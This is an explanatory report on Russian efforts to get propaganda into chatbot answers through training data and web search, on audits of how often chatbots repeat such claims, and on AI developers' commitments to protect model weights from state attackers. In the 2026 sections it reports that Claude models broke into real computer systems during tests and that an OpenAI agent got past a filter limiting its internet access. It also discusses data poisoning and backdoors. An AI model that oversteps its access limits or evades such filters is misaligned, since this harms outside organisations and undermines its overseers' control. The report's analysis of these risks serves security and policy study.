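VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, identified the network in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes at least 193 sites with shared infrastructure. The oldest date from 2013 and carried local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the operators added sites for towns across Ukraine. In June 2023 they launched five sites for Western countries, with names such as pravda-fr and pravda-en. "Pravda" is Russian for "truth". The network is not connected to the Russian media outlets of that name.

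The sites publish only posts that software has copied from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites and translated, often badly. One French article called France's foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "The Column". The five Western sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months.

The network then grew quickly, and by early 2025 it was using 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions, with content even in small languages such as Welsh and Basque, according to DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025). DFRLab is a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles per year. At least one site has since slowed down. The German-language site published over 800,000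 articles in three years, or about 730 per day, but averaged only 100 per day in June 2026, according to findings by the German broadcaster NDR reported in Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*.

The evidence that a Russian company runs the sites is strong. Archived pages carry the logo of TigerWeb, a web developer in Russian-occupied Crimea, and an email address belonging to its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko. DFRLab also found that TigerWeb's website shared an advertising code with some of the older news sites.

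There is less evidence of state control. Shevchenko worked in 2015 and 2016 for a company under the Russian-backed government of Crimea. VIGINUM also found technical similarities with Inforos, a network of sites that the United States says is run by Russian military intelligence, but could not confirm a link. It suggested that TigerWeb might be working for an unidentified client. Lawfare calls Pravda "Kremlin-backed", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

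### Sites with few readers

Together, the five Western sites had about 154,000 visits in November 2023. If they were still publishing at their summer rate, they received about three visits per new article. The sites are also unpleasant to use. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* describes pages with no search function, faulty scrolling and obvious mistranslations.

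In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* proposed that the Pravda network's intended readers were machines. The organisation uses the term "LLM grooming" for mass-producing false stories online to change what large language models write.

Other explanations are possible. VIGINUM thought the operators wanted to reach people through search engines, and found that the French site ranked near the top of Google's results for narrow queries about current events. DFRLab suggested that republishing Russian media under new names helps the outlets get around sanctions. A contractor might also be paid by volume and so have little reason to care who reads the articles. The sites are bad at attracting people, but their low readership doesn't show whom they were built for.

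### Training data and live search

Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers in two ways. A developer may collect a propaganda page for pre-training, which slightly changes the model's weights. Or the chatbot may find the page while searching the web to answer a user's question. In that case the weights stay the same, and the page affects only that answer.

A developer can immediately stop a chatbot from using a site in live search by blocking the site's address. The blocklist is hard to keep up to date because the network keeps adding new addresses, as Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025) points out. Blocking a site also doesn't affect what a model has already learned from its text, so the developer has to filter that text out before training.

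DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) shows that Pravda's articles are entering Common Crawl, a public web archive commonly used as training data. The archive held 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, which is still a tiny number compared with the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release.

The researchers could not test whether a model had learned from Pravda. They needed a large model without post-training, and the training data of the one they used, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. They tested it on other Russian material instead. Given the first sentence of an article by the state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.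 But the model could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from the operation's main site.

DFRLab concludes that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future answers about Russian foreign policy. The tests do not support that much confidence, because a model can memorise an RT article and still say that its claims are false. The group also cites the experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but those documents taught a model to respond to a rare trigger, which is a different task from changing what it says about a war that thousands of news organisations cover.

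### NewsGuard's 33 percent

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by Pravda 33 percent of the time.

According to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, NewsGuard chose 15 false claims and put each to the ten chatbots in three ways, which produced 450 answers. One prompt was an innocent question, one assumed that the claim was true, and one imitated somebody trying to spread it. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5 percent of answers, debunked it in 48.2 percent, and gave no clear answer in 18.2 percent.

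The audit shows that chatbots can repeat propaganda when someone asks about a story Pravda has spread. Because NewsGuard chose only claims it already knew to be false, the result does not mean that a third of all chatbot answers about Russia or Ukraine contain propaganda.

### A study that found 5 percent

Seven weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran a similar test in Manchester and Bern for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each in both cities, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 percent) linked to a Pravda site.

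The links depended heavily on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details that appear only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. Many news organisations have examined the claim that NATO troops are fighting in Ukraine, so a chatbot that searches for it finds good sources. Hardly anyone except Pravda has written about the claim that the Pentagon supervises exactly 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia, so the search returns Pravda. The researchers argue that the sites appear in answers because nothing better is available, and that successful grooming would have produced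 links for all kinds of questions.

The choice of topics explains only part of the gap between 5 and 33 percent. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five NewsGuard questions, the rate for those questions would have been 13 percent. The wording probably mattered too, since Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral yes-or-no questions and left out the prompts that pushed a chatbot towards the false claim. They also tested fewer chatbots, and by then search engines could return NewsGuard's report as a reliable source on some of these stories.

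Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never linked to a Pravda site, while Copilot gave 28 of the 34 links. The study does not explain where Gemini's false answers came from. Gemini may have drawn them from other websites or its training data, or made them up, which the researchers say they cannot fully rule out.

The two explanations also conflict less than the study's title suggests. If someone invents an event, no reliable source will have covered it, so the lie creates its own data void. That void explains how the story gets into a chatbot's answer, while grooming is a claim about why someone published it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately.

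### Audits from 2026

The newer audits also get very different results depending on the questions used. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. In July they asked each chatbot a neutral and a leading question about every story, and the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six pointed out the error.

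This is better than the 48 percent in NewsGuard's 2025 test, but the new test left out the prompts that imitated a propagandist, so the chatbots may have improved less than the figures suggest. NPR also found that the chatbots failed less often than ordinary search engines, which it counted as failing only when every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links, and Bing's summaries failed on most of the false stories.

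Two other audits found more failures. The British think tank Demos tested how models responded to claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda outlet that Yevgeny Prigozhin created and the European Union has sanctioned. InternetUA reports that of 3,000 answers from five models, about one in six supported the claims, 31 percent used them without mentioning their origin, and 52 percent refuted them. In October, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated false or contested pro-Kremlin claims in about 70 percent of answers. GDI chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, so its result supports the data-void explanation but is weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

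In Latvia, voters who ask AI search assistants questions in Russian see far more sources that hostile states own or influence than voters who ask in Latvian. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers collected from four assistants during the country's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited such sources in 34.6 percent of Russian answers, 9.8 percent of English ones and 4.0 percent of Latvian ones. Citing such a source does not prove that an answer was false.

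The Latvian rates did not rise as the election approached, which they might have done if a campaign had been targeting it. The researchers, who work at a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants find and select sources. The rates also varied considerably between assistants, which suggests that developers could reduce them.

### Evidence of intent

The most quoted evidence that Russians want to influence AI systems is a talk that John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who fled to Russia, gave to officials in Moscow in January 2025. He said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard presented its 33 percent figure as confirmation of this claim. But Dougan has his own network of fake local news sites, which NewsGuard had tested separately in 2024. VIGINUM and DFRLab traced the Pravda network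 to TigerWeb. Dougan also complained that existing models had learned from Western media and said "we need to train it from the Russian perspective", which sounds at least partly like a call for Russia to train its own models.

Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under American, British and EU sanctions, are stronger evidence. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the documents. The plans include reference websites built for AI developers to collect as training data, and a Wikipedia-style site with invented criminal allegations against Armenia's prime minister. A plan for Germany involved more than 200,000 web pages and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. A Kremlin communications official appears in the leaked chats under an alias.

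If the documents are authentic, a company working with the Kremlin intended to manipulate AI models. The documents don't show that TigerWeb had the same aim, or that the plans worked. A company that depends on government contracts has a reason to promise impressive results, and Alyukov and colleagues note that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

Pravda's technical design doesn't show what the network is for either. DFRLab found that the sites give web crawlers a complete directory of their pages, which makes the sites easy to archive. Ordinary news sites do the same so that search engines can find them.

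### What reaches users, and what companies have changed

Audits examine only chatbots' answers, so they cannot show how many people saw or believed a false claim. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbot users in the European Union see at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine every month. The organisation started with the number of people who get news from chatbots and assumed that each makes one visit a month. It then used Google search data to estimate how many visits concerned Ukraine, and also estimated how many answers each visit produced and how many of those answers Russia had influenced.

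An error in any of these steps carries through to the result. Counting one visit per person probably makes the total too low, since many people use chatbots more than once a month. The last step could easily make it too high, because ordinary users rarely ask the narrow questions on which chatbots do worst. In the Harvard study, chatbots never linked to Pravda when they answered questions about well-known claims.

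Companies have mostly fixed individual failures. After NPR shared its results, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for the questions they got wrong. Google said it had updated some answers, but objected that the questions were rare and that many supposed failures still gave users helpful context. OpenAI told reporters it filters harmful content and works to detect covert influence campaigns.

These changes don't help with the next invented story. GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites linked to hostile states for chatbots to exclude from their searches. Such a list would reduce citations of Pravda, but a false story can also spread to sites not on it. Publishing reliable information about the story is slower but works wherever the story appears. NPR cites research which found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers when developers include them in training data.

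### Chinese state media in training data

The strongest evidence that a government's messages influence models through training concerns China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., Nature, 2026) compared a large open collection of Chinese web text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. It found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the collection. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. For text that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent.

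To test the effect, the researchers trained an open Llama model further on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of cases. Training on other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. Commercial models were also more positive about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on newer models and found the same pattern.

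The influence extends beyond China. Across 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language, models described the government more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is only a correlation, and the researchers say that each of their studies, taken alone, has other possible explanations.

Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional. The Chinese government wrote the articles for its own citizens, and developers collected them along with the rest of the web. A government that wanted to influence models on purpose could also censor the reliable reporting that would contradict its version, which Pravda cannot do. Blocking known state websites would remove little of this text, since only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site.

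## What AI developers have promised against state attackers

Developers control who can access their model weights, although they cannot keep a government's articles off the web. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a document explaining how they will manage their models' most serious risks, and it usually includes a promise to protect the weights. Developers generally do not claim in these promises that they can keep out a leading state's hackers.

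### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic makes one of the most detailed promises. It introduced its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Under the policy in force at the time, these protections should make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and Anthropic lists which attackers it means.

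The standard covers activists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us", for example by combining attacks in new ways or recruiting an insider. It also excludes about ten non-state groups with similar resources.

Anthropic widened the exclusions in May 2025, the month it introduced the protections. Until then, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version also excludes any "sophisticated" insider, which it defines as someone who has access to systems that process the weights, or can request it. The standard therefore covers only the insiders who would find it hardest to steal a model. It's unclear how the definition applies to technicians at the cloud companies whose data centres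 run Claude.

Anthropic's reasons concern the main harm ASL-3 is meant to prevent, which is people with basic scientific training using a model to make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to what a capable state could already do. It also thought large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model by tricking the safeguards than by stealing the weights. This reasoning makes sense for weapons, but a state may want the weights to save money or to find flaws in other countries' networks, and the standard gives no assurance against a state that targets Anthropic for those reasons.

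### What the 2026 policy changed

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. The policy separates this promise from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do as models become more dangerous.

The industry-wide recommendation is security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 unilaterally. It argues that if one careful company paused to improve its security while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, or if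 it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risks and it has not.

Even SL4 might not be enough, because RAND did not design it to stop a leading state's top-priority operations. A model that could automate AI research would probably be a top priority for a rival government. Anthropic says in its safety roadmap that it could plausibly have such a model as soon as early 2027.

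### Other developers

Google is the other company that uses RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 is meant to stop a single professional hacker. All three levels are recommended minimums, and Google's actual security may be much better.

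xAI's framework of August 2025 says that its security is sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models, which leaves out states altogether. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security for models that reach its "High" capability level, but does not list which attackers that security should withstand. Meta's framework of February 2025 promises protection against theft of its most dangerous models as far as this is technically feasible and commercially practicable. That wording would let Meta decide that stopping a state was too expensive.

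European and Chinese developers have published less. The French company Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires a security plan. In China, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed joint safety commitments in December 2024, but these are general and set no standard for resisting foreign intelligence services. Many leading Chinese models are free to download, so their developers have less reason to guard finished weights.

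### What outsiders have checked

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies, none of them Chinese or from the EU, on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54 percent, so all of them could score higher by adopting practices already in use.

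The scores measure how well each document describes a company's whole approach to risk, of which security against theft is only one part. The researchers read published policies and did not test any defences, so a company could score well and still be easy to steal from. Anthropic's score also predates the 2026 rewrite of its policy. The study is more useful for judging whether outsiders could hold a company to its commitments, and it found that they mostly could not. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

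Anthropic promises more outside review than most developers, but little of it tests security. Every year it pays a third party to check whether it followed the policy's procedures. It must get an outside review of a regular risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review, but the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that it had not requested one of the August 2026 report.

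The protections have also failed in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. The filters are part of the ASL-3 package, though they prevent misuse rather than theft. Claude models also broke into real computer systems during security tests. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar of Texas says that Anthropic did not notice the earliest case for about three months, until OpenAI disclosed a similar incident and Anthropic searched its records. These tests ran on another company's systems, and Anthropic presumably watches the servers that hold its weights more closely.

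No developer is known to have published the results of an outside team's attempt to steal its weights. A detailed account would help real attackers, but a developer could publish the outcome without describing the method.

### What each measure would stop

The frameworks and RAND's proposals rely on similar measures, each of which blocks only some routes to the weights.

| Measure | What it makes harder | What could still work |
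|---|---|---|
| Giving fewer people access to the weights | Using a stolen password or recruiting one of many employees | Recruiting somebody who still has access |
| Two-person approval | Theft by one bribed or deceived employee | Two people working together, or a software flaw that avoids the check |
| Limits on outbound traffic | Copying the weights out quickly over the network | A slow theft of compressed weights, or carrying out a storage device |
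| Confidential computing | Reading the weights in a hacked server's memory | A physical attack on the chip, or a flaw in its design |
| Vetting of staff | Getting an agent hired | Recruiting an employee who has already passed |
| Checks on hardware | Delivering tampered computers or components | A small malicious circuit added by the chip's own maker |

Most of these measures do little to protect research ideas.

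Anthropic described its own security measures in October 2024 as non-binding plans. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and then receives only temporary access. Researchers work through tools that do not let them handle the weights directly. Anthropic also planned to place fake model weights on its network as bait. Honest employees have no reason to open them, so an attempt would strongly suggest an intruder. It also planned to buy employees' computers directly from vetted manufacturers and to search its offices for listening devices.

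Two-person approval is one of the few measures that would seriously hinder a recruited insider. If an intelligence service had a 10 percent chance of recruiting any given employee, and the attempts were independent, it would have only a 1 percent chance of recruiting a particular pair. It could try other pairs, but every failed approach risks a report to the company. The second person also has to check the request before approving it. At Google, a colleague swiped Ding's badge for him, and a busy engineer might approve a request just as readily.

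### Changes in August and September 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a company-wide security programme that began in April. Anthropic had concluded that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. It reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic unless someone has allowed it.

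The programme overlooked tests, especially those run by outside companies, and Claude broke into real systems during such tests. After those incidents, Anthropic paused some of its security testing and built software that stops a model when it tries to escape its test environment. It now asks outside testers to keep the model off the internet by default and to monitor it as it works. These rules protect other organisations from Claude, and the isolation would also make it harder for a model to send out its own weights.

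OpenAI changed its practices after its own models broke into Hugging Face. In August it paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that at the end of the month OpenAI published plans for better security around such models, along with a review of the incident by METR, an independent testing organisation. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter meant to limit its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models could use tools.

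No state was involved in the September incident, but it is relevant to protecting weights. Developers rely on limits on outbound traffic when other defences have failed, and the limit in this case failed against a program that was not trying to steal anything. A filter on one training run is probably weaker than the controls around stored weights, but OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to compare them.

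### What security costs

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated that meeting the ASL-3 security standard would require 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks, or 250 to 500 people at a company of 5,000. During the 2026 programme, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. Some researchers moved from training models to security and safeguards. By early summer, most teams had met their targets and could return to their earlier work.

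Protection against states would disrupt researchers' daily work more. On a network with no outside connection, they could not freely download software, look something up in the same window or send a job to another data centre. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built trial environments, mainly to measure how much they would slow people down, and had left most of the matching physical security for later. In its roadmap, Anthropic gives no figure for the slowdown but says it will soon run some models for use in isolated environments. This should be easier than isolating research, since a finished model only has to receive requests and send answers.

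The same roadmap describes a cheaper measure against tampering. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, and began adding digital signatures to text passed between its internal systems. The signatures have so far caught one harmless error. They could reveal an intruder who altered a model's answers on the way to the user, but not a backdoor trained into the official weights.

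A company that accepts these burdens while its competitors do not will fall behind, so Anthropic makes some of its promises depend on what others do.

### Legal duties

Most risk management by AI developers is still voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note, but a few governments have begun to write some of it into law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to name the attackers they intend to withstand, including non-state outsiders, insiders, and any others they expect. The code does not require them to withstand a leading intelligence service. It also asks developers to report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days.

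California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework covering several topics, including how they protect unreleased weights. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to promise little, because a theft by a state would not by itself break a framework that excludes state attackers.

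The California law also requires developers to report certain incidents, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer that knew an intelligence service had stolen its model and was using it quietly would not have to report the theft. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. In a policy proposal from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommends a broader rule that would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical incident. This would fill much of the gap in the public record of thefts, provided that developers noticed them.

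### Lessons from other dangerous industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examines how the United States enforces security in other fields. It covers seven sets of rules, including those for nuclear plants, chemical plants and health care, and draws on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. In each case, the body that created the rules believed that market forces alone would not produce enough security.

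The rules worked best when they combined a capable authority, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and penalties. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied. Laws on AI developers so far are strongest on publishing plans and reporting incidents. They are weakest on checks, because they don't require the government to test developers' security by trying to break in.

RAND compares four ways of applying these lessons to AI:

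| Approach | Level of security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards for all high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Approval required to sell AI to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The first approach would need a new law and a new institute in the Commerce Department. Government teams would inspect developers and try to break into their systems, and the authority could suspend a company's operations. This is the only one of the four approaches that RAND expects to set a standard high enough to defend against foreign states. The second would apply only to companies that want federal customers, and its requirements might have to stay lenient so that those companies don't opt out.

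Mitch and colleagues say that strict government rules may be justified if advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but that lighter arrangements make sense if the danger is smaller. The ratings in the table are their own judgements, since no country has tried all four approaches on AI developers. Even a strong programme can lapse, as the federal security rules for chemical plants did in 2023 when Congress let their legal authority expire.

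### Should governments help guard the weights?

The argument for state help starts from the fact that a leading intelligence service has more resources and legal powers than a company. Gekker and colleagues write that AI companies face threats from states that none of them can handle alone. They want governments to share classified warnings with developers, help vet their staff, and pay for protection that no company could justify commercially. Anthropic similarly writes that, without help, it would probably find it difficult or impossible to make its models highly robust against misuse by state-level actors.

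Sharing warnings is the easiest kind of government help to justify. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has targeted a particular laboratory or knows of a flaw in a particular product, and the laboratory has no other way to find out. Passing on that warning requires little government control over the laboratory.

Deeper involvement raises harder problems, because an agency that designs a company's defences learns where they are weak and might want access to the models or their users' conversations for its own purposes. The CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to foreign governments. Given that precedent, a European ministry might be less willing to put confidential documents into an American model if American intelligence helped to guard it.

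Secrecy can also weaken oversight of a company. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to show its complete risk reports to all employees with regular clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200. It said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. This is sound security, but it means fewer people can notice if the company understates a danger. If parts of the work became classified, an employee who warned the public might face prosecution rather than dismissal.

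Limiting access to the weights also gives more power to the people who keep it. If a handful of executives and officials controlled a very capable model that no one else could examine, they could misuse it or train it to secretly serve them. Anthropic partly addresses this by recommending that the industry adopt controls that bind even a company's chief executive. An equivalent check on the government would have to come from courts, legislators or independent inspectors with clearance to see what they are checking.

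Developers who publish their weights object instead that security rules written for secret models could make publishing illegal or too expensive. Publishing lets researchers everywhere test a model for backdoors and lets small companies build on it. The EU's code and California's law avoid the problem by requiring protection only for weights that the developer has not released. This is reasonable for models that pose limited danger. But if a government believes that a model would be dangerous in the hands of a foreign state, it cannot consistently demand protection against theft and ignore a developer who publishes the same model.

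These objections are strongest against secret control and weakest against inspection. A government could test a developer's defences without running the company or holding its model weights, then publish whether the developer passed and keep only the details confidential. This would not make the developer safe from a leading intelligence service, but outsiders would no longer have to rely on the developer's own description of its security.
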